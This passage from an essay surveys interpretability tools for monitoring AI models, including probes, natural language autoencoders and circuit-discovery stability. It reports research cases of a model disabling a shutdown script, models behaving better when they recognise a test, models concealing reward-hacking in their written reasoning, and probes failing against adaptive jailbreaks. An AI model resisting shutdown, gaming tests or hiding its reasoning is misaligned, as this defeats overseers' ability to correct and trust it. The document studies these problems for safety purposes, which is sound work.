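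Their experience with sparse autoencoders did much to change their minds. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's internal values as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set, much as a transcoder does for the output of an MLP. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how closely a small set of features could reproduce the original values. They had predicted that a probe built on such features, being interpretable, would hold up better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. This counts against one argument for located components, that a monitor people can interpret will also be more reliable. The team still values sparse autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for.

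Nanda and colleagues now recommend starting with the easiest methods, such as prompting, probes, reading the model's written reasoning, and steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal values to change its behaviour. Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misbehaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests but had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to map the circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector.

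The DeepMind team doesn't insist on internal signals either. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning, suspected that two conflicting instructions were causing the behavior, and added a line to the prompt giving shutdown priority. The model always complied after that, so they didn't investigate further.

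That method works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour, and Anthropic's interpretability team worries that this will become less true. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how the team shifted over the past year from a long-term programme of decomposing models into interpretable components to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may do more of their problem-solving without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that white-box monitoring has become more urgent.

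Written reasoning was an incomplete guide even before these models appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* describes an experiment in which models learned to exploit flaws in their scoring and disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases. Training can make written reasoning less reliable, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning reads may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what determines its answers. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function, the part of training that decides which outputs to reinforce. The same error affected two other Claude models.

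Lindsey's team, however, wants to go beyond detecting unwanted behaviour and find its root causes, for instance when investigating incidents. This requires some explanation of why a model acted as it did. The two laboratories agree that methods should be tested against practical safety problems, but it is less clear whether they agree on how much explanation those problems require.

VLMs often answer without written reasoning. If the model answers "red" and stops, an overseer has the picture, the question, one word with its probability, and the model's internal values.

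### How to build a probe

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, from Astral Codex Ten, calls the linear probe "the dumbest possible technique". In its version, a researcher averages a model's internal values over many contexts involving cats to get a direction that represents cats. Most monitors use a fitted classifier instead. Building one to detect wrong answers about colour would take five steps.

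1. Choose where to read. The last token is the natural position, at a layer late enough for the relevant information to have reached it. Trying several layers costs little.
2. Collect labelled runs. The researcher puts some thousands of questions to the model, stores the vector x at the chosen place each time, and records y = 1 if the answer was wrong and y = 0 if it was right.
3. Fit the probe. A linear probe computes p = σ(w·x + b), where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which penalises confident mistakes most.
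4. Set a threshold on a second set of runs. A low threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms.
5. Measure both kinds of mistake on a third set, which should include the ordinary questions that make up most of the traffic.

As an invented example, suppose x has only three entries, (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), and fitting has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.6. Then w·x + b = 1.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.0, and p is 0.73. This is above a threshold of 0.7, so the alarm sounds.

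The second step matters most for what the monitor will detect. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict errors. An overseer who wants to detect answers drawn from memory needs labels showing which answers those are. Ordinary pictures can't provide such labels, because the image and the model's memory give the same answer. She could use recoloured pictures instead, but she would have to assume that the probe also works on ordinary pictures, for which she has no labels.

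### Probes in Gemini

Several members of the DeepMind team have since built probes for a commercial product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble requests from people who defend computer systems. A probe uses values that the model already computes. The alternative, having a second language model read every request, can double the cost of running the service if the second model is as capable as the first.

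The researchers read one layer from the middle of the model at every token, so they needed a rule for combining the token scores into one. The simplest rule, taking the average, fails on long inputs. Suppose a harmful request takes up ten tokens that score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the alarm sounds when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 50 tokens, the average is (50 − 40) / 50 = 0.2, and the alarm sounds. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it is (50 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.94, and the alarm doesn't sound. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

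Kramár and colleagues therefore tried rules based on a maximum. Their MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, takes the highest token score for each set and adds those scores together. Another design computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. In the invented example, the window containing the request would score 5 however long the prompt became. These designs worked much better on long inputs, even though the researchers trained them only on short ones. Training on long inputs directly would have cost more than ten times as much.

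They set each threshold on validation data by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for harmless traffic. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and the test data were of a different kind from the validation data. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

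In a combined system, the probe classifies requests that it scores very low or very high, and a language model classifies the rest. Sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide. A combination of this kind cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request.

The probes' main weakness was still changes in the input. The new designs handled differences in length, but multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks still caused problems, and good results across all these kinds of input also required more varied training data. The probes did not much reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini, so a company with heavy traffic considers such signals good enough to use,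 at least alongside other safeguards.

Gemini accepts images, but the study gives no evidence about them. Its nine listed kinds of test data range from ordinary traffic to automated attacks, and none consists of images. The dilution problem could well recur in VLMs. A small object may cover only five or six of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens, and a probe that averages over all 576 could miss it.

### Predicting hallucinations before the answer

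Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for VLMs in *HALP*. They tried to predict, before a model produced its first word, whether it would hallucinate. They took 10,000 image-question pairs from six existing test collections, including questions about whether an object is present, optical illusions, trick questions and mathematical diagrams. Eight open models with 2.2 to 12 billion parameters answered all the questions, and a language model compared each answer with a reference answer and marked whether it contained a hallucination.

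The researchers then took three kinds of internal value from the pass over the image and question that precedes the answer. The first is the average output of the vision encoder, before the language model receives anything. The second is the state at the last visual token inside the decoder, and the third is the state at the last token of the question. They read the two decoder states at five depths. For each kind of value and each depth they trained a separate probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on 80% of the examples and evaluated it on the rest. These are the AUROCs, with the decoder states taken from the final layer:

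| Model | Vision encoder | Last visual token | Last question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4-VL 5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The last question token is the best place to read in seven of the eight models, and FastVLM is the only exception. Kogilathota and colleagues stress that the best place differs between models, but their figures support a weaker claim. They give the 0.79 from Qwen's vision encoder as an example, though the last question token is the best place in Qwen too. The exception still matters in practice, because an overseer who used the usual location in FastVLM would get a monitor not much better than guessing.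 Finding the best place takes little compute, since running all eight models over the 10,000 examples and training every probe took about ten hours on one consumer graphics card.

The gap between the columns probably arises because only some of the probed states depend on the question. The encoder's output does not, and neither does the state at the last visual token when the image comes first. A probe on either must give the same score to every question about a picture, whether someone asks for the colour of a strawberry or the number of seeds on it, so it can learn only that some pictures tend to cause errors. The last question token is the first of the three places where the state can depend on both the picture and the question.

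The label "hallucination" also covers more than invented objects. Two thirds of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and a wrong answer to a maths problem can count as a hallucination. The probes therefore predict something close to error in general. The training and evaluation examples came from the same six collections, so the probes could rely on shortcuts such as recognising which collection a question belongs to.

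Even a real AUROC of 0.93 would leave an overseer with many false alarms if errors were rare. Suppose the probe's scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that flags 5% of the right answers, the probe would catch about 67% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, it would flag about 34 wrong answers and 48 right ones. With a stricter threshold that flags 1% of right answers, it would flag about 20 wrong answers and 10 right ones, and miss 30 errors. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on what the system does with flagged answers. Sending 48 questions to a larger model unnecessarily would do little harm, but users would notice if the system refused to answer them.

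An early warning is of little use when the answer is one word, as in Basu and colleagues' test of an attention monitor. For a description several paragraphs long, a warning before the first word could save computation and protect readers who would otherwise trust the opening lines.

### Turning internal values into text

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe will look for. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are meant to avoid this by translating a model's internal values into plain English. As The Decoder explains in *AI safety tests have a new problem*, each autoencoder consists of two modules. One converts a vector from inside the model into a written description, and the other rebuilds the vector from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two together, rewarding them for bringing the rebuilt vector close to the original. The descriptions read like accounts of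 the model's processing, but the training objective doesn't require them to be true.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down, and it declined to blackmail him. Its visible reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its internal signals included "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test more than 5% of the time. In most of those ten, the model's written text hardly ever mentioned a test. This would change how an auditor interprets the model's good behaviour.

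*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the DeepMind position, criticizes the method because nobody can trace which part of a vector led to a given description, and because the module that writes the descriptions may hallucinate. The reward offers some protection, since a description has to contain enough information to rebuild the vector. But the description could still include false details if the second module had learned to ignore them.

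The examples in The Decoder's article are text scenarios, so they don't show how well the method would describe a visual token. If it worked for VLMs, an overseer could look for a phrase such as "strawberries are usually red" in the description of the last token, without building a probe for strawberries, colours or memory. She would still have to check such phrases against cases where she knew the source of the answer.

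### Information that the model has but does not use

Critics of probing object that a model may hold information without using it. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. They trained the model in four simulated environments using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. In one environment it had to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and in another it had to combine number cards to make 12. At 11 points during training, they asked it simple questions about what it was shown, such as how many holes there were or what value a card had. They also trained probes to read the same facts from the vision encoder and two layers of the language model.

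The model's answers improved by up to about 11 percentage points, while the probes on the vision encoder hardly changed. For the cards, the encoder probe was between 98% and 100% accurate throughout, so the values could already be read from the encoder before training began. But the probes on the language model's layers improved. In the lake environment, accuracy at the middle layer rose from 81% to a peak of 93%. The researchers conclude that training taught the language model to make better use of what the encoder already supplied.

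To test this, they took the untrained model and, without changing its weights, added a fixed amount to the attention that visual tokens received, by default in the later half of the layers. This recovered part of the improvement from training, so the untrained model must have had visual information that it did not use. Training itself raised the attention per visual token only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36 of the average for all tokens, so other changes probably contributed too. Zhang, Liao and colleagues connect their results with what Liu and colleagues had called "seeing but not believing", in which a VLM picks up the relevant visual evidence internally but does not fully use it in its answer.

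Their figures also show that a low probe score doesn't prove that information is missing. In the lake environment, before any training, the encoder probe was right only 66% to 69% of the time, compared with 81% for the probe on the language model's middle layer. The language model gets its information about the lake only from the encoder, so the extra information must have been in the encoder's output in a form that the encoder probe couldn't extract.

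A patching experiment can test whether a model's answer depends on the information a probe reads. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. They took a second run with a different strip and question, and copied its whole state at the last token into the original run, one layer at a time. Up to layer 20 of 36, the answer stayed the same in at least 99.6% of cases. A probe might well read something about the picture from that token at layer 15, but the answer did not depend on whatever differed there between the two runs.

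When the state was copied between layers 23 and 29, the model answered with the letter from its own strip at the position chosen in the other run. The state at those layers therefore held the position but not yet the letter. Copying transferred the other run's letter only from layer 30 onward, in at least 95% of cases. An overseer who probed layer 25 for the letter might find nothing and conclude that the answer was still undetermined, although the state already held the position the letter would come from.

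Defenders of probes can accept all this. An alarm has to predict an outcome, and a signal can do that without causing the outcome. Kramár and colleagues want to know whether a request is harmful. That is a fact about the request, so it doesn't matter to them whether Gemini uses the information in its reply. If Kogilathota and colleagues' probes could predict which questions about scans a hospital's model would get wrong, the hospital could send those scans to a radiologist without knowing why the model fails on them.

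A mismatch between the information present in a model and the information it uses can serve as a warning sign. A monitor could compare the model's answer with the output of an early-layer colour probe like those that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained. If the probe gives "blue" and the model answers "red" to a question about the strawberry in the picture, the monitor can flag the error without anyone knowing which heads were responsible. Such a monitor would need a probe for each property it covers. It would also need a way to recognise questions about what is usual, such as the typical colour of strawberries, for which "red" would be correct. It would still miss cases in which the encoder never captured the colour.

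Prediction is a weaker basis when conditions change. A signal that the model doesn't use may correlate with errors only because of the questions in the training set, and then it will fail on other questions without any visible sign. Causal evidence could help an overseer foresee this failure, though the DeepMind team's disappointment with interpretable probes is a reason not to count on it. She can also retest the probe whenever the inputs or the model change, which takes little work if she can get correct labels. Labels for right and wrong answers are easy to get where somebody later checks the answer, but much harder to get for answers drawn from memory.

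## The case against relying on located components

Suppose two auditors study the same model on the same task, but choose slightly different questions and corrupt the input in slightly different ways. Each finds a short list of components that passes the usual tests, but the lists share few components. The auditors would not know which components to watch, and a developer could present whichever list made the model look better.

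Sceptics think this happens often, and that a localisation result may reflect the method and the dataset as much as the model. Located components have an advantage over probes because a causal test links them to the behaviour, but they lose much of that advantage if the sceptics are right. Most of the evidence comes from text-only models, many of them far smaller than the VLMs an overseer would examine, so it suggests what could go wrong in VLMs but not how often it does.

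### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME, an editing method for text models, changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer, as MultEdit does in LLaVA. ROME's developers chose the layer by causal tracing, assuming that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, the study compared two measurements at nine of the model's 28 layers.

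1. Tracing effect. They added noise to the subject of the sentence, such as the name of a university in Madrid, and restored the clean MLP outputs in a band of five layers. They recorded how much of the lost probability of "Spain" came back.
2. Edit success. They used ROME to make the model answer "Sweden" instead, and scored the edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

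Here P is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97 / 0.98, or 99%.

At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. If the assumption were right, the correlation would be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

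These two percentages exaggerate the problem somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other editing methods, a second dataset, another model and stricter scores, including one for whether an edit still worked after paraphrasing. They also made the editing task more like tracing, for example by having the edited model produce the correct fact from a noisy input. Across all these versions, the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation.

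Hase and colleagues base their explanation on how layers add to the residual stream. An edit at one layer may outweigh what several other layers contribute, so a developer can overwrite a fact at a layer that doesn't normally supply it. They still consider tracing informative about where a model carries factual information, but not about which layer to edit. They also caution that their results cover short English prompts and may not extend to models larger than GPT-J.

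*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested the same link in reverse, from successful edits back to location. The researchers picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the edit to each one that would make the model most truthful. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as editing 16 heads, although probes on those five heads did not read truthfulness accurately. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that a developer has located the source of a problem, because editing a different component might have worked too.

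MultEdit's success only partly answers this objection. Edits to early layers did work best in LLaVA on average over many facts, as tracing had suggested. But ROME's default layer also works well on average, yet Hase and colleagues found that tracing a *particular* fact didn't help to choose the layer for editing it. An average over LLaVA's facts can't show whether the same is true there. MultEdit also mostly corrected answers that LLaVA had got wrong or inserted facts about obscure landmarks. Those edits show that early MLPs are good places to write new facts, but they are weaker evidence of where LLaVA keeps the facts it already knows.

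The objection is most serious for repair. A monitor only reads a component, so it doesn't matter whether that component is the best one to edit. The ablations by Lietzow and colleagues are also harder to dismiss than an edit, because searching for the best edit to a head can introduce behaviour that the head never produced. Setting a head's output to zero involves no such search, although it can still disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the head's normal function.

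### How the search shapes the circuit

Many circuit searches look for edges, meaning connections from the output of one component to the input of another. To compare two circuits, researchers usually compute the Jaccard index:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an overlap of 72 / 128, or 0.56.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when a researcher repeats the search with slightly different data or settings. They tested GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 on three text tasks: identifying which of two people receives something, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than a given one. In one test, they drew 100 new datasets from the original examples with replacement, so some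 examples were repeated and others left out. The average overlap between the circuits was 0.56. Circuits varied more for the two Llama models than for GPT-2 small.

Part of the problem is that a connection's importance really does differ between inputs. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects in GPT-2 small exactly, by intervening on one connection at a time, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient-based estimate, the kind most searches use, it often exceeded the mean. A ranking based on such noisy averages can easily change when a few examples change.

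The circuit found also depended on the search settings. On the task about years, two configurations of the search gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for the instruction-tuned Llama model. Each circuit reproduced the model's answers about 80% of the time, yet they shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Some of the low overlap is due to the difference in size, since the overlap would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

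Other results in the same study are weaker evidence for the sceptics because the circuits were poor explanations of the model, and poor explanations are likely to differ from one another. On the task about two people, the circuits for this Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also count every edge equally, so the circuits could share a stable core even if their other edges vary.

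They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 redrawn datasets exceeds 0.8. Two circuits of 100 edges each would need to share about 89 to reach that threshold. An overseer could run a similar check on a search for attention heads with little extra computation. Once she has patched every head on every picture and stored the scores, she can redraw the pictures a hundred times and repeat only the averaging and selection, without running the model again.

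Better estimates can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined EAP-IG, the leading gradient method. It moves the input in small steps from the corrupted version to the clean one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the component's output. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change that occurs in that step:

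EAP-IG score = total change × average gradient

new score = sum over steps of (gradient × change in that step)

Suppose an output stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 1 in the second, and the gradients are 4 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. Most of that score comes from the first gradient, even though the output did not change in that step. The new method multiplies each gradient by the change in its own step, which gives 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. In four text models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, circuits found with the new score overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

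Circuits found with the new method still depended on wording. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts that followed different sentence templates but posed the same task. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task that users can phrase in countless ways. In one example, they tried to make plural verbs more likely by patching a circuit found on another prompt, but the model came to favour singular verbs instead.

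This seems to conflict with the average overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found when they paraphrased the prompts. The results probably differ because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An average can stay stable even when the individual circuits vary. This variation is a serious problem for a monitor, which has to judge one question at a time, in whatever wording the user chooses. Salazar and colleagues found that listing the permitted answers shifted the route of visual information in Qwen3-VL-4B, which suggests that VLMs have the same weakness.

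### Choosing a list and scoring a circuit

A small rule at the end of a search can determine which components an overseer would watch. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared an ordinary version with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. In each, they ranked the attention heads by how many circuit connections passed through them and kept the top ten.

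Sheng and Fu compared lists of heads from two different models and found an average overlap of 0.67, or roughly eight heads out of ten. But many heads had equal scores, and the researchers had broken ties by the order in which the software listed the heads. When they broke ties at random, using the same circuits and scores, the overlap fell to 0.03. A tie-breaking rule that few readers would notice can therefore make two models appear to share a mechanism. The low figure doesn't show that a search on one model is unstable, because the lists came from different models.

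When they repeated a search on one model and compared groups of connections, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size. An overlap figure therefore needs a chance baseline. The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found in VLMs held up better against chance. Their search on a new set of pictures recovered most or all of the original promoting heads, whereas a random selection of similar size would have recovered only a few per cent.

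Sheng and Fu also have evidence in favour of located components, which shows that components found by an imperfect search can still have a specific effect on behaviour. In the sparse model, they removed the components that appeared in the circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in the circuits for single rules. Accuracy on the multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%.

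Researchers might hope to settle disagreements between circuits by choosing the most faithful one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this method picks the better circuit. They ran four search methods on four tasks in pretrained text models and paired circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then checked whether the higher-scoring circuit in each pair also gave the right kind of answer more often on 100 new prompts. For three of the tasks, that meant the same answer as the full model.

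The table gives the share of pairs in which the worse circuit got the better score. The figure after the comma is the average loss on the new prompts in those cases, in percentage points. The columns differ in what replaced the signals outside the circuit.

| Search method | Values from another prompt | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9%, 1.8 | 23.1%, 2.6 | 44.1%, 4.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4%, 1.1 | 46.2%, 1.5 | 37.6%, 1.4 |
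| ACDC | 20.6%, 0.9 | 25.2%, 1.3 | 39.9%, 1.4 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2%, 2.0 | 18.8%, 4.3 | 42.9%, 11.8 |

With values from another prompt, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, choosing by the score was usually correct and the mistakes were small. A one-point loss on 100 prompts is about one answer, so many of these cases could be due to chance. With zeros, choosing by the score was not much better than guessing, and the mistakes for Edge-SP were large.

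Geng and colleagues think the replaced signals cause the problem. A circuit's components still receive inputs from outside the circuit, and when a researcher replaces those inputs, the components may behave in ways they never would in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it handles the replacements. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about a twentieth of the groups of replaced connections was enough.

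Their standard for the better circuit also has a weakness. They measured answers on the new prompts after replacing the outside signals with values from another prompt, so this test, too, uses an altered model. It can show that two reasonable measures disagree, but not which circuit the intact model uses.

Faithfulness is even less reliable for a single answer, which is what an investigator has after an incident. The score is the circuit's effect on the output divided by the full model's effect, which is tiny for some prompts. If the full model changes the output by 0.1 and the circuit changes it by 0.6, faithfulness is 600%, although the circuit is off by only 0.5. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 edges whose score was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, while larger circuits missed it by up to about 80. The researchers consider these extreme values mostly harmless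 because they come from the division. An investigator can avoid them by comparing the circuit's output directly with the full model's.

### Different circuits, same computation

Two circuits that share few edges may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence for this reply to the sceptics. The researchers gave five text models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran the circuit search three times for each model in each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

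Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the circuits for rare and common tokens on other frequency bands, and the edges that seemed specific to one band also helped on the others. A core of edges found in most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Swapping internal values between runs with rare and common tokens also indicated that the models represented the two interchangeably. Without these tests, an auditor might have concluded that the models had separate mechanisms for rare and common tokens, because the circuits looked different and those for rare tokens were larger.

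Repeated searches within a single band also returned different circuits. The researchers infer that many sets of edges can carry out the copying, and that each search finds one of them more or less by chance. They call the apparent difference between bands "phantom specialization".

A negative result is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. The team therefore trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different groups of components, and the tests detected the difference. This control is encouraging for oversight because the choice between prompt and memory resembles the one that overseers of VLMs care about. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave much the same result as the copying task.

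The reply doesn't settle the dispute about wording. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the tokens but kept the form of the prompt, while Wu and colleagues changed the sentence template. Wu and colleagues take the lack of overlap between templates as a sign that the model has several redundant algorithms for one task, but the copying experiment shows that a lack of overlap isn't enough to establish this. Their example of a patch that backfired is better evidence, but it is a single case. Finding out whether the model computes the answer differently would require testing the circuits from each template on the other templates.

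The copying experiment also does not rule out finer differences, because its circuits consist of connections between whole components. Two kinds of token could still use different features inside the same head, or different positions in the sequence. A monitor that reads a head's output might be sensitive to those differences.

If the reply is right and a VLM has many interchangeable circuits for answering from memory, another search might have found different components. A monitor may still work well, provided that the components it watches are active whenever the model answers from memory. Ablation experiments don't establish this, so the overseer would need to record the components during ordinary use. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs, which seems a sensible way to choose what to record.

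Interchangeable circuits are a bigger problem for an auditor who has to rule out every backup route, because no number of searches guarantees that she has found them all.

### Heat maps and the object in question

A reviewer with no training in circuits may prefer a heat map, which colours each part of the image by its influence on the answer. The causal tracing by S and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the bright area will cover the object in question, even though she will expect it to. The strength of their evidence depends on how they measured the match between the bright area and the object.

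They began with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. They patched one visual token at a time in the vision encoder and compared the share of the lost score that it restored with the position of its image patch, using

match = area shared by patch and object box / area covered by either

Across 100 examples, the correlation between influence and match was 0.06. For six VLMs, including versions of LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and on how the researchers corrupted the image. Some individual tokens had a strong effect, so the low correlation wasn't due to the image having no influence.

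The match score is a poor measure of whether a patch lies on the object, because it also depends on the size of the box. A patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 1/20, or 0.05. S and colleagues present a token with a match of 0.049 that restored 72% of the lost score as an example of an influential token with little overlap, but it could lie wholly within the object. For large objects, patches inside and outside the box receive nearly the same score, which weakens any correlation. Other influential tokens had a match of exactly zero, so they did lie outside the box. The finding therefore holds for some tokens, but the correlations probably overstate how general it is, and the researchers themselves describe the evidence from VLMs as preliminary.

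Influential tokens plausibly lie elsewhere because attention in the vision encoder moves information between positions. After several layers, a token from the corner of an X-ray may carry details about the lung. A highlighted patch over the lung might also wrongly reassure a radiologist, because the token there could be carrying information about a hospital label at the edge of the picture.

Testing whole regions gives a clearer answer than restoring single tokens. The attention knockout by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues showed that LLaVA depends on the relevant objects' patches as a group. A map of single tokens may not show this dependence when several tokens carry the same information. Someone without access to the model's internal values can run a cruder version on an X-ray by covering the suspected lesion and asking the question again. The test also needs a control in which an area of the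 same size is covered elsewhere, since a grey rectangle is unusual on an X-ray and might change the answer by itself.

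## Whether circuits carry over between images and text, tasks and models

Finding a few attention heads in one model, for one kind of question, can take hundreds of thousands of patched runs. An overseer would soon fall behind if she had to repeat the search for every new type of prompt and every new release, so she would want to reuse earlier findings. Ideally, she could reuse the list of components, such as 16 heads in layers 15 to 21. If the list fails in a new setting, the description of the mechanism may still hold, for instance that the model first finds the right object and then reads its colour. If the description fails too, she can reuse only the search procedure and has to run it again.

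### Between text and images

Text prompts are easier to write and control than pictures, so an auditor would save a lot of work if a circuit found with text also explained how a VLM answers from an image. Nikankin and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters), Pixtral (12 billion) and Gemma-3 (12 billion). They prepared five tasks in two versions, one with the data in words and one with corresponding data in a picture:

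- Counting: how many objects of one kind appear in a list or a picture.
- Arithmetic: the result of a calculation with two numbers, typed out or shown as an image.
- Order: the colour of, say, the third object from the left.
- Facts: an athlete's sport, a musician's instrument or a landmark's country, given a name or a photograph.
- Mood: whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

The factual task excluded photographs that gave the answer away, such as a basketball player holding a ball, so the model had to recognise the person and recall the sport. The models did better with text than with images in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Gemma, for example, counted correctly 89% of the time from words and 73% from pictures.

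The researchers found a circuit with a faithfulness above 80% for each version, then split each circuit by where its components act: at the data (the picture or the text that replaces it), at the words of the question, or at the last token, where the answer forms. They compared the text and image circuits using the same overlap index as Méloux and colleagues, applied to components instead of edges.

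As an invented example, two circuits of 100 components that share 30 have an overlap of 30/170, or 18%. Nikankin and colleagues put the average overlap between text and image circuits at about the same figure, 18%. When they compared the parts of the circuits, they also corrected for chance:

corrected overlap = (overlap − overlap of random circuits) / (1 − overlap of random circuits)

In a model with 1,000 components, two random circuits of 100 components would share about ten, an overlap of 10/190, or 0.053. The corrected overlap in the example is (0.176 − 0.053) / (1 − 0.053), or 13%. After this correction, the real circuits overlapped by 38% at the last token. They overlapped by only 12% at the question's words, although those words were nearly the same in both versions. At the data positions they had almost nothing in common, even though the researchers ignored position there and compared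 only which heads and neurons took part. Gemma's circuits were also separate, although its developers had trained its language model on images from the start.

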